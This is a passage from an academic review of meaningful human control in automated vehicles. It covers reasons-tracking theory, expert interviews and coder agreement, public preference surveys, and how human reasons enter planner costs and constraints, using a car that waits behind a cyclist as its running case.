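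People often hold a distal reason without any proximal ones. A taxi passenger wants to reach the station but may have no opinion about which lane to take, and a driverless car has to decide the rest, as a taxi driver does. Different people tend to hold reasons at different points on the scale, with drivers near one end and governments near the other. The following table applies the scale to the cyclist case. The last column gives a change that should affect the behavior of a car that tracks the reason.

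| Level | Typical holder | Reason in the cyclist case | Change that should matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Driver | Brake to keep a safe gap | The cyclist speeds up |
| Manoeuvre | Driver | Get past the bicycle | The cyclist is about to turn off |
| Plan | Passenger | Reach the office on time | The meeting moves to the afternoon |
| Norm | Legislature | Keep cars on their own side of the line | A new law lets cars cross to pass slow cyclists |
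| Value | Society | Protect people on the road | The cyclist is a child who wobbles |

The Tesla in the original incident would presumably adjust its gap if the cyclist sped up, and it would comply with a new law once engineers updated its software. It would not respond to the change in the meeting unless someone had entered that information.

The scale also shows how this idea of control differs from the engineer's. Classical engineering accounts focus on what the controller can make the vehicle do. By that standard, the driver in the fatal Florida crash of 2016 was in control, because the car would have slowed if he had braked. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that the car responded to his proximal reasons. But he also had a distal reason, to arrive safely, and the car did not respond to it. It detected neither the truck nor his inability to intervene, so it never slowed down and pulled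 over.

The engineer's kind of control is causal. In *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, Mecacci, Santoni de Sio and Simeon Calvert describe theirs as rational. A person can have rational control when the system reliably behaves in line with that person's reasons, even if the causal connection is extremely weak, as it is between a software designer and a single swerve years later. They judge the influence of a reason partly by how directly it explains the behaviour. But a reason can seem to explain behaviour that it didn't influence. We could explain the Tesla's waiting by society's concern for cyclists, although the car would have waited just as long if the cyclist had been waving it past. We can tell whether the car follows a reason only by the counterfactual test of whether it would behave differently if that reason changed.

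To illustrate how a car might use the scale, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give it a simple rule of responding to the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. They imagine John, who is going home on autopilot late at night when he comes across a crashed car. He knows he ought to help but wants to keep going, so he grabs the wheel and accelerates. His car disconnects the wheel and pedals, pulls over, and tells him to put on his safety vest and help, because the duty to rescue is more distal than his plan to get home. They say they are not necessarily advocating cars like John's, and that a different rule could give drivers more freedom. In the cyclist case, their rule would keep the car behind the line, however late the passenger is.

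### People outside the car

The cyclist does not fit easily on this scale, because the cyclist's unease is very close in time to the behaviour, but the cyclist has no controls to operate. The original version includes people outside the car mainly through the law, as it does the crash victims in John's story.

Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio sort everyone involved at a zebra crossing into four levels. Pedestrians and other vulnerable road users are at level 1, drivers and passengers at level 2, vehicle designers at level 3, and the road authority and society's laws and values at level 4. Levels 1 and 2 are about equally proximal, so putting pedestrians first is an ethical decision, which the researchers justify on the grounds that pedestrians are the most vulnerable and suffer most from a lack of control. *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*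 (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023) likewise proposes a framework in which occupants, designers and governments have roles alongside the driver.

At the crossing, the traffic system responds to the people at the lowest level whose reasons are compatible with those of every level above. A pedestrian who crosses lawfully has priority, so the car stops even if the driver does not want to. If the pedestrian stands in the road just to hold up traffic, priority passes to the driver, who may honk or steer carefully around them. The pedestrian can then no longer block the road, but the law still forbids the car from hitting them.

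How this rule applies to the cyclist depends on how we interpret the road authority's reason. If the reason is to keep cars on their side of the paint, it conflicts with the wishes of both the driver and a cyclist who would like the car to pass, so the car waits. If the reason is to prevent head-on collisions, there is no conflict when the oncoming lane is empty, and the car can do what the cyclist prefers. Level 4 contains both laws and values, so the rule is compatible with either reading.

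### Motives and justifications

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, points out that the items on the proximity scale are intentions, plans, goals, norms and values, which are not strictly reasons. He argues that treating them as reasons hides an ambiguity between two meanings of the word.

A motivating reason is what moves someone to act. On one influential account, it is a mental state combining a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, and on the dominant view it is a fact. Veluwenkamp gives the example of Alida, who takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it will rain and does not want to get wet. If the day turns out dry, she had a motivating reason but no normative one. People can also get the facts right but misjudge what they count in favour of. Both kinds of reason occur at every level of the proximity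 scale, since we can be mistaken about our careers as well as about when to brake.

Veluwenkamp argues that tracking has to concern normative reasons. Theories like Fischer and Ravizza's are meant to explain why we excuse people who act under hypnosis or from an irresistible addiction. Such people do have motivating reasons. An addict wants a high and believes the drug will provide it, but can't respond to the facts that count against taking it. If meaningful human control gets its plausibility from these theories, it should require the same responsiveness.

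The two readings lead to different car designs. Suppose the law permits passing and the opposite lane is clear, so the driver's reasons could determine whether the car passes.

| The driver's situation | Car that follows motives | Car that follows normative reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Merely impatient, with nowhere to be | Treats the impatience as a reason to pass | Finds little or no reason on the driver's side |
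| Believes she is late, but has misread the time | Treats her as late | Treats her as on time |
| Relaxed, but about to miss a train | Detects no hurry | Counts the train as a reason to pass |
| Thinks a cyclist's fear does not matter | Leaves the fear out | Counts the fear anyway |

When the driver is merely impatient, the second car might still pass, because the cyclist may prefer it. The car would then be following the cyclist's reason, and would stay back if the cyclist preferred that. The driver may also have a weak reason to pass, since it is a fact that waiting is mildly unpleasant.

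Motives are easier to detect than reasons. A driver can push the accelerator or press a button marked "hurry", but no sensor shows whether the hurry is justified. The interviews with Tesla drivers and the steering experiment also recorded what drivers wanted, so they are mostly evidence about motives.

The normative reading gives considerable power to whoever decides what counts as a reason. John might reasonably object to a car that overrules him because somebody else has worked out what he ought to do. Part of the answer is that people's wishes are often among the facts that count, and a passenger's wish to go somewhere is usually reason enough to take them there. Some philosophers go further and tie all normative reasons to a person's motivations. Veluwenkamp replies that several of them mean the motivations people would have under ideal conditions, so a car still should not follow people's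 actual motivations. His reading seems clearly better for safety, at least, because the cyclist's protection should not depend on whether the driver cares.

### When a reason belongs to everyone

Veluwenkamp then raises a problem for his own reading. An agent-relative reason belongs to a particular person, as when a man visits his mother because she is his mother. An agent-neutral reason holds for anyone, as when he visits her because it will produce some happiness. Classical utilitarianism, which tells everybody to maximise happiness, makes all moral reasons agent-neutral. Veluwenkamp argues as follows:

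1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. Tracking plays an important part in telling us this.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot play that part.

If he is right, meaningful human control is incompatible with utilitarianism and with many similar theories. He bases the first premise on the purpose of meaningful human control, which is to prevent responsibility gaps. A weapon that always minimised casualties might serve a worthy aim, but if it killed someone unjustly, we could not work out from that aim whom to hold responsible. The second premise has support in the Delft literature. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, for example, write that identifying who holds the reasons helps to determine who is in control, and to what extent.

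The argument depends most on the third premise. If the car gives the cyclist plenty of room because a collision would hurt, a utilitarian would count that as a reason equally for the passenger, the engineer and the legislator. The car's response to it therefore does not show that any one of them is in control. Motives do not have this problem, because a motive is a state of mind and always belongs to someone.

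The problem also arises for people who are not utilitarians. Suppose the passenger has a duty that *she* should not injure anyone, and the engineer has a duty that *he* should not. These duties are agent-relative, but both apply when a cyclist is in the way and neither applies when the road is empty. The car's behaviour varies with both duties together, so we cannot tell from it which one the car is following. Tracking can show whose reasons the car follows only when people's reasons diverge, as when the passenger's meeting moves and nobody else's plans change.

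Veluwenkamp considers three replies. Defenders of the theory could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but this would tie a design standard for cars to a disputed position in ethics, and it would not distinguish the passenger from the engineer. They could return to motivating reasons, but they would then lose the support of the theories of responsibility and face the problem of the impatient driver again. Or they could use tracking only to judge whether the car responds to the right reasons, and use tracing to identify who is responsible for what it does. He finds this last option the most plausible.

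Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), writing outside the literature on vehicles, answer Veluwenkamp's objection by appealing to roles. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* discusses AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, such as one that handles the email of a research group's leader. The leader gives the agent a "normative agenda", which sets out its purposes, its limits, the considerations it should weigh and the conditions for handing back control. Confidentiality may matter to everyone, but her agenda includes it because her institution has a confidentiality policy, and it includes mentoring because she supervises students. The reasons that the agent tracks are therefore hers, by virtue of her roles. Baum and colleagues concede that this restricts the theory to cases in which there is such a person.

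When applied to cars, the appeal to roles works better for some people than for others. A robotaxi company sets rules for its fleet and has duties as an operator, so the reasons in those rules are in this sense the company's. But the cyclist has delegated nothing to the car and given it no agenda. This appeal also relies on evidence beyond the car's behaviour. To find out whether a reason entered through the company's role, we would have to ask who wrote the instructions and in what capacity, which looks a lot like tracing.

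Separating tracking from tracing, as Veluwenkamp prefers, handles the cyclist's case better. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio count pedestrians and cyclists as controllers of the system when it follows their reasons. They conclude that designers should make sure the system never responds to people who lack the knowledge and awareness a controller needs, and they suggest educating road users for the role. Taken literally, this means a car should disregard the reasons of a six-year-old on a bicycle, although the law would still protect the child. If tracking does not confer responsibility, the car can respond to the child without making the child answerable. But tracing alone then has to identify a responsible person, and given how supervising drivers behave, that person will often have to be someone other than the driver.

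### Who is relevant?

Even if we knew who is responsible for the car, we would not know whose reasons it should follow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition explicitly requires only that the reasons be human, and leaves the choice among human reasons to a judgement about norms and values. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to record that judgement in a "moral operational design domain", which adds moral limits to the usual technical ones, but somebody still has to make the judgement. Interviews with experts can suggest whose reasons to consider, but they don't establish whose claims are legitimate.

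One approach is to count the reasons of everyone the car's behaviour affects. That includes the passenger, the cyclist, the drivers queueing behind and anyone coming the other way. It also includes residents, who may have the queue outside their houses, or extra traffic if cars start avoiding that road and using theirs. It is hard to say where the list should end.

Another consideration is whether the person chose to be involved. The passenger chose to travel in an automated car, but the cyclist did not choose to share the road with one. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio suggest that it may therefore be unfair to make cyclists adapt to the cars. This supports giving cyclists' reasons priority, but it is little help in weighing the reasons of the drivers behind, who did not choose the automated car either.

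If authority determines whose reasons the vehicle should follow, the legislator's take priority. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggested that an automated car should always obey all traffic rules and sometimes also follow unwritten conventions that reflect road users' interests, but possibly not an individual driver's idiosyncratic version of them. On this view, the Tesla was right to stay behind the cyclist.

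The maker is the most awkward candidate. Its engineers decide in practice how the car treats everybody else, but Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio argue that the engineers have no authority to legalise rule-breaking, because the public does not control the company. Human drivers may break a traffic rule if doing so is necessary to avoid a substantial risk and proportionate to that risk, and if they remain answerable for it. Crossing the line just to save the passenger time would not qualify. The maker also has commercial reasons, such as avoiding lawsuits, which might favour a car that waits indefinitely behind bicycles.

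In the cyclist case, whether the car should pass can depend on whose reasons count. If only the legislator's rule counts, the car waits. If the passenger also counts, and so does a cyclist who wants the car to go past, there is a case for passing when the lane is empty, and counting the drivers behind strengthens it. But if residents had asked for the solid line after several crashes outside their homes, their reason would favour waiting, and the car's sensors could not detect it.

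## How can designers find out which reasons matter?

Residents asked for the solid line after several crashes, but a designer would learn this only by asking them or somebody else who knows the road. The same is true of many of the reasons a car is supposed to follow. Designers can interview experts, survey the public, study recordings of human drivers or consult the law, but these sources lead to different conclusions about the cyclist.

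### Eighteen experts and thirteen kinds of reason

Suryana and colleagues contacted 35 specialists in automated vehicles, and 18 agreed to an online interview. Twelve worked in universities and six in industry. Seven were in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in the United Kingdom and one in Israel. Their fields included motion planning, human factors, ethics and law. The researchers found the first participants through their own professional networks and others by referral. This is a common way to reach specialists, but people who recommend one another may think alike.

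The researchers began the interviews with general questions about what an automated vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, which moral aspects it should consider, and how these would affect the plan. They then separated each behaviour that an expert recommended, such as slowing down near pedestrians, from the justification for it, such as protecting people who are easily hurt. If an expert did not state a justification, the researchers inferred it from the context. They grouped the justifications into 13 categories. The table gives an example of each, and the last column shows how many experts Suryana cites for that category in the dissertation.

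| Category | What an expert wanted the car to do | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction management | Slow down visibly, so that a pedestrian knows it is safe to cross | 9 |
| Safety | Leave extra room where something blocks the view | 8 |
| Rule compliance | Obey traffic signals and signs | 6 |
| Fairness | Adjust its driving to protect the people most at risk | 6 |
| Social appropriateness | Drive politely and avoid moves that look threatening | 5 |
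| Comfort | Avoid harsh braking | 4 |
| Efficiency | Avoid hesitating so much that it disrupts traffic | 3 |
| Cultural adaptation | Give way according to local custom | 2 |
| Environmental impact | Keep traffic flowing smoothly, to cut emissions | 1 |
| Acceptance | Drive in a way that passengers find comfortable and reassuring over time | 1 |
| Continuous control | Keep monitoring its surroundings, even on a routine stretch | 1 |
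| Vigilance and readiness | Avoid relying on the driver to stay alert on long automated drives | 1 |
| Control transition | Warn the driver in good time before handing over | 1 |

Some of these categories overlap. A car that seems rude could fail on both social appropriateness, which is about how people outside the car see its behaviour at the time, and acceptance, which is about whether people come to trust such cars at all. Cultural adaptation is more distinct. One expert pointed out that a Dutch cyclist usually keeps going until a pedestrian clearly steps into the road, which people in California might consider wrong. A car that gives way correctly in one place could get it wrong in the other. Another expert wanted to limit this adaptation, so that cars would still obey the rules at roundabouts where local drivers behave unpredictably.

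No new category appeared after the fourteenth interview, and the researchers take this as a sign that they had spoken to enough people. They checked this only afterwards, since the number of interviews depended on who was available. The last column of the table gives some reason to doubt their conclusion, because five of the 13 categories come from one expert each. The list would have been shorter if one of those experts had been unavailable, and a nineteenth expert could easily have made it longer. Suryana and colleagues say that the list is not exhaustive and mostly reflects Western norms. They suggest adding regulators, insurers and urban planners.

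They also did not recruit anyone as a cyclist or a passenger. Some of the experts, especially the Dutch ones, presumably cycle to work, but the claim that cyclists find it stressful to have a car behind them is second-hand. Researchers can test such claims directly. *Safety Assessment of the Interaction Between an Automated Vehicle and a Cyclist*, by Oskina, Farah and colleagues, describes a field experiment in which a vehicle approached 29 cyclists from behind and either followed or overtook them. The scenarios covered both manual and automated driving, but a person always drove, for safety. An experiment like this can show how cyclists react to a particular distance or speed, which engineers and ethicists can't reliably guess.

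### Should the car pass?

The experts then watched a video of the cyclist case and read a description of it. The passenger has an important meeting and will be on time if the car keeps its current speed. The cyclist is going half as fast as the car, and no safe passing zone is in sight.

The researchers first asked what everybody on the road would do next, so many of the answers are predictions. Experts who expected the car to stay behind the cyclist mostly cited traffic rules and safety. Five experts thought the person in the car would take over and overtake. This is a reasonable guess about a Tesla, but it avoids the problem by putting a driver back in charge. When experts assumed nobody could take over, they brought up other reasons, such as emissions, public acceptance and how the car interacts with people around it. The reasons designers collect therefore depend on whether experts think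 someone in the car can take over, so anyone designing a driverless taxi would have to tell them that no one can.

At least six experts also thought the car *should* pass the bicycle, even if it had to cross the double line. They said that staying behind would cause disruption, discomfort and higher emissions. One of them added that following a bicycle for a long time is hard work for a supervising driver.

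Only one expert, who was also the only specialist in the law of automated vehicles, said that the car should stay behind the cyclist. This expert argued that manufacturers program cars to follow traffic rules and should continue to do so. A sample of six lawyers and one engineer might have answered quite differently, so it would be a mistake to treat the result as a lopsided vote.

Finally, the researchers described what three people in the scenario wanted and asked the experts to rank them. The passenger wants to pass the cyclist and get to the office on time. The cyclist wants a safe distance from the car. The road policymaker wants the car and the cyclist to keep to their lanes for everyone's safety. One expert refused, arguing that legal and safety obligations should settle the matter, not preferences. The other 17 answered as follows.

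| Whose intentions matter | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Road policymaker | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Passenger | 0 | 7 | 10 |

Those who put the cyclist first mostly mentioned that cyclists have nothing to protect them. Those who put the policymaker first saw rules as the basis for safe and predictable traffic, and some thought policymakers represent the public. Nobody put the passenger first, because the car protects the passenger, who in this case only wants to be on time.

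From the ranking and the open answers, Suryana and colleagues derive three guidelines:

1. The safety of the most vulnerable road users comes before the interests of better protected people.
2. The car obeys the law by default. It may depart from a rule when strict obedience would endanger vulnerable people or harm collective interests, for example by causing confusion or indirect risks, but only if safety is fully maintained.
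3. A departure from the rules has to serve the public and not just the convenience of the people in the car.

Comfort, efficiency and the environment still count, but only when they do not compromise safety.

This order is sensible, but the ranking supports it less than it seems to. The researchers wrote the three intentions, and they gave the cyclist and the policymaker a concern for safety and the passenger a meeting to get to. The result shows that the experts put safety above punctuality, as expected, but not that they put cyclists above passengers in general, since they weren't asked about a passenger with a medical problem such as chest pains. One expert who ranked the cyclist first had said earlier in the interview that the car should protect its occupants first in uncertain situations.

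The ranking also does not determine what the car should do. The cyclist in the description wants a safe distance, and the car can provide it by staying behind or passing wide. The expert numbers printed with the answers imply that two of the five people who ranked the policymaker first had also said the car should cross the policymaker's lines. They may have thought a policymaker who cares about safety would not mind.

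The second guideline depends on what "fully maintained" means. Overtaking always adds some risk, and so does pulling out of the driveway. In the earlier version of the study, Suryana and colleagues report one interviewee's observation that a car aiming for zero risk might never move. Without a figure for acceptable risk, two engineers could both follow the guidelines and still disagree about whether the car should wait or overtake.

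### When the coders disagree

Before forming the 13 categories, the researchers sorted the experts' reasons into the four levels of the proximity scale, which they call moral, strategic, tactical and operational. Pairs of researchers did this independently, deciding for each reason whether each level applied. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

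kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders go through 100 reasons and each calls 20 of them strategic. If they picked their 20 at random, they would still agree on about 68 reasons, mostly because both said no. If they actually agree on 84, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement, kappa is 0.5. A kappa of 1 means they always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance.

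For moral reasons, one pair of coders reached a kappa of 0.77, which is good, and for tactical reasons one pair reached 0.62. But kappa was only between 0.11 and 0.22 for strategic reasons, and between 0.00 and 0.18 for operational reasons. The researchers attribute the low agreement to ambiguous answers and overlapping themes, and note that disagreement can be a sign that a question is partly subjective. They discussed the differences until they agreed on everything.

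Two coders can agree about most reasons and still get a kappa near zero. This can happen when a label is rare, because they can agree on nearly every item by not applying it. Experts mentioned few operational reasons, so rarity could explain the low kappa for those, but it is a weaker explanation for strategic reasons, which came up in eight of the 13 categories. For both kinds of reason, knowing that one researcher had applied the label would have told you little about whether a colleague had.

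The agreement figures also cover only part of the analysis. A single researcher extracted the reasons from the interviews, and the group worked out the 13 categories together after settling their differences. Kappa therefore does not measure whether another team would have found the same reasons or categories. The public dataset, *Processed data from expert interviews on reasons and principles* (2025), contains the lists of reasons and the agreement figures. It leaves out the recordings for privacy, so other researchers could sort the reasons again but could not repeat the extraction.

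The low figures are a practical problem for someone writing a specification, because a car's behaviour could depend on labels that trained researchers could not apply consistently. Take the reason "don't hold up the drivers behind". One engineer might call it strategic, because it concerns efficient travel, and another might call it tactical, because it concerns this particular manoeuvre. Under the rule that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate with John's car, more distal reasons override more proximal ones, so the first engineer's car would let this reason override a tactical reason to hang back, while the second engineer's would not.

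One team can agree through discussion on which level each reason belongs to, but another team could discuss the same reasons and agree on different levels. It would be safer to specify each reason by the change in circumstances that the car should respond to. Two engineers can both test "If more than a few cars are waiting, look for a place to let them pass," even if they assign it to different levels.

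The study is also unclear about what the coders were sorting. Suryana and colleagues say they use Veluwenkamp's distinction and collect reasons that justify an action. Yet they define the four levels as kinds of "motivations", sometimes adding "or intentions", and the ranking task uses intentions as a proxy for reasons. The earlier version of the study defined the levels as principles, goals, decisions and control actions. This is not much better, because a control action such as braking is something a person has a reason *to do*, rather than a reason itself.

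An expert who says that the driver will take over because he is late for work has only made a prediction. The study separates predictions from recommendations in its results, and designers should take only the recommendations as evidence of what a car ought to do. This distinction becomes more important as others use the 13 categories, for example in prompts for AI models that recommend driving decisions.

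### Asking the public

Eighteen experts cannot speak for everyone who uses the roads, so several groups have surveyed the public. The best-known survey is the 2018 Moral Machine experiment, which asked people around the world who should die in an unavoidable crash. *Self-driving but guided by people* (Reed, Houghton and colleagues, 2023) quotes one of its dilemmas, in which a car's brakes fail and it can either hit three elderly people who are crossing against the signal or swerve and kill its three passengers, one of them a boy. Preferences varied between cultures, which matters for anyone hoping for a universal rule. But critics objected that such dilemmas are extremely unlikely. The experiment also doesn't cover situations where no one is going to be hit, such as an ordinary encounter with a cyclist.

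Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, use choices of this kind to produce something that a car could calculate with. An ethical goal function gives each possible action a score based on its morally relevant features. The researchers used six features:

- physical harm
- psychological harm
- how far the person affected caused the danger
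- whether that person has had the chance to live a full life
- legality
- environmental harm

Each feature had four levels. Physical harm, for example, ranged from none to death. The participants were 89 Dutch university students. Each answered 24 questions, choosing either one of two actions by the car or leaving things as they were.

The model assumes that people score each option by giving each of its features a weight and adding them up. The probability of choosing an option is *e* raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all the options. The computer searches for the weights that make the students' choices most probable. This has an advantage over asking people how much they care about legality, because many of us would struggle to answer that but can still choose between two concrete outcomes.

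To test the model, the researchers repeatedly fitted it to four fifths of the data and used it to predict the rest. It was right 63.8% of the time on average. Random guessing would be right a third of the time with three options, or half the time if people ignored the third. The model therefore predicts choices better than chance, but more than one prediction in three is still wrong. One likely cause is that the model gives everyone the same weights. If half the students cared only about the law and the other half only about harm, those weights would fit neither group. Gros and colleagues say that a more complex model could represent individual differences but would need more participants.

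The function fits the cyclist case badly because it leaves out delay. An earlier list of features included it, but the researchers kept only the five that people had consistently rated most relevant, and added environmental harm. The function therefore gives no weight to the passenger's meeting or to the time of the drivers in the queue. Perhaps this is right, but the researchers decided it before the students answered any questions. The students were also reading about hypothetical situations, and Gros and colleagues want to check the results against realistic simulations and more varied groups. They propose updating the function regularly as people respond to how cars behave.

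Reed and colleagues studied a more ordinary vehicle, a self-driving city bus, through a survey of more than 2,000 people and two workshops. Safety, legality and trust mattered most to participants, and cost mattered least. People broadly agreed that self-driving vehicles should not take risks to save time and should protect all road users equally. Equal protection may be compatible with the experts' priority for vulnerable people, though the two seem to conflict. A bus that protects everyone equally still has to take more care near a cyclist than near a truck, because the cyclist is easier to hurt.

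The participants were much less consistent about breaking rules. In the workshops, they strongly favoured vehicles that always obey the rules, but in the survey, people preferred breaking a rule to causing an injury. Reed and colleagues suggest that people may have understood the scenarios differently. Breaking the law was also much easier to justify in the survey question than in the cyclist case, where waiting injures nobody. The workshop participants would probably have told the Tesla to wait, which only one of the experts clearly did.

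Surveys can show whether a rule would be widely acceptable and supply the numerical weights that interviews don't. But the answers depend heavily on which cases researchers describe. A majority can also be unfair to a minority. If most respondents drive and few cycle, the average answer may undervalue cyclists' unease, and a larger sample would not correct this.

### Learning from recorded driving

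Engineers can also train software on what drivers do instead of asking questions. Reed and colleagues describe this as a common way to handle the huge variety of traffic, in which the system is shown many situations and learns to associate them with the correct behaviour. It learns things that people do but can't explain, such as how long to wait behind a bicycle before passing, or how to edge forward at a junction so that others understand. It could also learn that people give way differently in Amsterdam and Los Angeles, if it has recordings from both.

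Recordings do not show a driver's reasons. A driver who passes a cyclist may be in a hurry, feel sorry for the cyclist, or be copying the car in front, and the recording looks the same. A large collection of recordings helps somewhat, because it shows how behaviour changes with the situation. If drivers pass sooner when the opposite lane is clear, oncoming traffic evidently makes a difference to them. But no road camera records that a driver's meeting has moved to the afternoon, so the software cannot learn how that affects the driver's behaviour.

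Learning from recorded driving can at best reveal motives, and only those of drivers. People sometimes squeeze past cyclists because they are impatient, and software trained to imitate them will squeeze past too. Engineers can remove the bad examples, but they need a standard for what counts as bad, and they cannot get it from the data. A driver may also be comfortable with a gap that frightens the cyclist. Serious crashes are rare in ordinary recordings, so the software is trained on few examples of the situations in which its choices matter most.

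Reed and colleagues point out that human learners get explicit instructions along with practice, and already have years of experience understanding other people. They conclude that developers have to specify ethical values explicitly. *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* (2024) likewise recommends combining learned software with an explicit goal function, built from values that researchers collect from the public and revise over time. The car could then learn from recordings how to pass a bicycle smoothly, while people decide when it should pass.

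### Consulting the law

Traffic law has an authority that interviews, surveys and recordings lack, because a legislature has already weighed some of the competing interests and can be held accountable for the result. The law is also public, so a cyclist can know what to expect. However, it often states a rule without the reason for it. A solid line means a car must not cross, but a designer can't tell from the line whether the authorities were worried about a hidden bend, a school entrance or residents' complaints. Designers who want to know when an exception would be harmless therefore need other sources.

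Rules also give little guidance on how *well* to drive. Regulators have tried to address this with models of a "competent and careful" driver. Suryana and colleagues describe a set of these models from United Nations Economic Commission for Europe guidelines. The models represent how a skilled person would respond when another car cuts in, or when the car ahead brakes or changes lanes and reveals something in the road. Testers compare the automated vehicle with the model, using measures such as the time gap to the car ahead and the time left before a collision. If the vehicle does better, they consider it safer than a competent and careful human.

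This is a good way to test emergency reactions. It gives engineers numerical targets and sets a higher standard than the average driver, who may be tired or looking at a phone. Suryana and colleagues argue that it works because emergencies are ethically simple, since everyone involved benefits if the car avoids the crash. But one competent and careful driver might wait behind the cyclist while another passes with plenty of room. If both are safe enough, engineers cannot use measures of collision risk to choose between them.

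Lawmakers could choose which reasons matter, however. Reed and colleagues mention a European Commission expert group that called for careful thought about when automated vehicles might be allowed to break traffic rules. An exception like the British one for slow cyclists also includes a number, so engineers can use it more easily than most of what the experts said about stress, fairness or the flow of traffic.

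## How are human reasons built into a vehicle's planner?

A figure like the British 10 miles per hour has no effect until an engineer puts it into the software that drives the car. It can go in several places, and the choice affects how easily other considerations can outweigh it.

### From the camera to the steering wheel

The software in an automated vehicle usually runs in sequence. Perception software uses data from cameras and other sensors to estimate where the cyclist, the lines and the other vehicles are, and where they are heading. The planner uses this estimate to choose a path and manoeuvre. The controller then works out the steering, braking and accelerating that the path requires. As *Exiting the Simulation* (2022) explains, the controller also tracks errors during the drive and feeds them back to the planner for correction.

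Planning is itself layered. *Model Predictive Control Based Trajectory Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) describes an architecture with separate levels for navigation, which concerns roads, guidance, which concerns lanes, and stabilisation, which keeps the car on its path almost continuously. These are close to Michon's strategic, tactical and operational levels. *Analysis of a Modular Autonomous Driving Architecture* (2024) describes the top submission to a competition in the CARLA driving simulator. Its behaviour planner makes high-level decisions, such as which lane to use, and its motion planner looks for a safe and feasible movement to carry them out. In a car like this, the behaviour planner would decide whether to pass the cyclist, and the motion planner would decide how to do it.

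Planners commonly compare paths by giving each one a score, called a cost, and choosing the path with the lowest. A human reason can be included as a penalty that adds to the score. Suppose crossing a solid line adds 50 points and each second of delay adds one. The car will cross the line to save 60 seconds but not to save 30. If an engineer lowers the penalty for crossing to 20, the car will also cross to save 30 seconds.

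Costs suit reasons that come in degrees, and they can account for people outside the car. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), the planner can include the risk that other road users face from the car. To do this, it has to estimate how uncertain each of them is about the car's movements, since a cyclist cannot see the car's planned path. *Analysis of a Modular Autonomous Driving Architecture* notes that the challenge in motion planning is often to find weights that balance the costs and produce the desired behaviour. A team could adjust the weights until the car drives as desired without considering what they imply about cyclists and passengers.

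A reason can also enter as a constraint, which rules out certain paths however well they score otherwise. Typically, a path must avoid collisions and must not require the steering to turn faster than the hardware allows. If the solid line is a constraint, the vehicle may not cross it, however long the delay. Constraints suit duties that should never be traded against other goals, but they can conflict. No path then satisfies them all, so the planner needs a fallback.

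A chapter in *Autonomes Fahren*, a book on automated driving, argues that a single cost function cannot encode all of a vehicle's ethics, partly because the car has too little information about the people around it to calculate outcomes accurately. The chapter still describes costs as a useful and even vital part of the software.

Finally, engineers can leave the planner unchanged and add a separate program that checks the plan, or the car's behaviour so far, and requests a new plan if something is wrong. This is convenient for engineers who did not write the planner. But the program can only reject a plan, so the planner must be able to produce a better one.

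### Control as a sum

Calvert and Mecacci (2020), in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, made one of the first attempts to put meaningful human control into numbers. Their model consists of three short definitions:

control = tracking + tracing

tracking = safety score + duration score

tracing = knowledge × capacity

The safety score rises with the car's sideways distance from the cyclist and from the centre line, and falls with its speed. The duration score falls the longer the car takes to pass, or the further it is from its desired speed. Knowledge grows with every cyclist the car meets, and capacity shrinks with the proportion of passes that go badly. The car overtakes when

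2 × knowledge × capacity × safety score > duration score

Waiting lowers the duration score, so the longer the car waits, the less safety it requires to overtake. Experience also lowers the safety required. For example, with a duration score of 0.4, a car with no bad passes (a capacity of 1) needs a safety score above 0.5 to overtake at the starting knowledge level of 0.4. As its knowledge approaches 1, a score just above 0.2 is enough. An experienced car may well be able to manage with less room, but it also leaves less for the cyclist.

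In the simulation, the car met a weaving cyclist 200 times. The cyclist rode at 4 metres per second, and the car's preferred speed was 12. Once the car began to overtake, it carried on whatever the cyclist did. If the cyclist swerved into its path, the model recorded a "bad experience" and added one centimetre to the car's target gap for future encounters. Bad experiences became rarer over the encounters, and the total score for control rose.

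Calvert and Mecacci say that the case only demonstrates a mechanism and that many of their choices are arbitrary. For example, they add the tracking and tracing scores together, but know of no evidence for or against doing so. Adding the scores lets a high tracking score make up for a low tracing score, although the theory requires both tracking and tracing.

The tracing score's deeper problem is that it improves as the car gains experience, whereas tracing is supposed to concern a person who understands the car. A car could pass 200 cyclists without any engineer understanding it better. The model assumes that drivers or designers are aware of their role. It also leaves out norms, values and the law because they are complex, so the simulated car never has to decide whether to break a rule.

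### Three people and their scores

The supervision framework that Suryana and colleagues published in 2025 does include the law. The framework is a separate check on top of an ordinary planner and controller. The planner builds a path out of short, ready-made movements, searching for the combination with the lowest total penalty for length, lack of smoothness, closeness to obstacles, and use of areas that traffic rules forbid. The controller follows the chosen path using model predictive control, which at every step calculates the best steering and acceleration for a short period ahead.

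The supervisor calculates reason scores for the policymaker's interest in lane discipline, the cyclist's in safety and comfort, and the driver's in arriving quickly. Each score is 1 until the car crosses some limit, then decays exponentially.

| Score | Equals 1 if | Otherwise equals |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker's compliance score | the car is on its own side of the centre line | e^(−0.2 × metres over the line) |
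| Cyclist's distance score | the car is more than 8 m away | e^(−0.2 × (8 − distance in metres)) |
| Cyclist's comfort score | the car has spent less than 5 s within 8 m, or is now further away | e^(−0.2 × (seconds within 8 m − 5)) |
| Driver's time score | the car has spent less than 10 s within 12 m of the cyclist, or is now further away | e^(−0.2 × (seconds within 12 m − 10)) |

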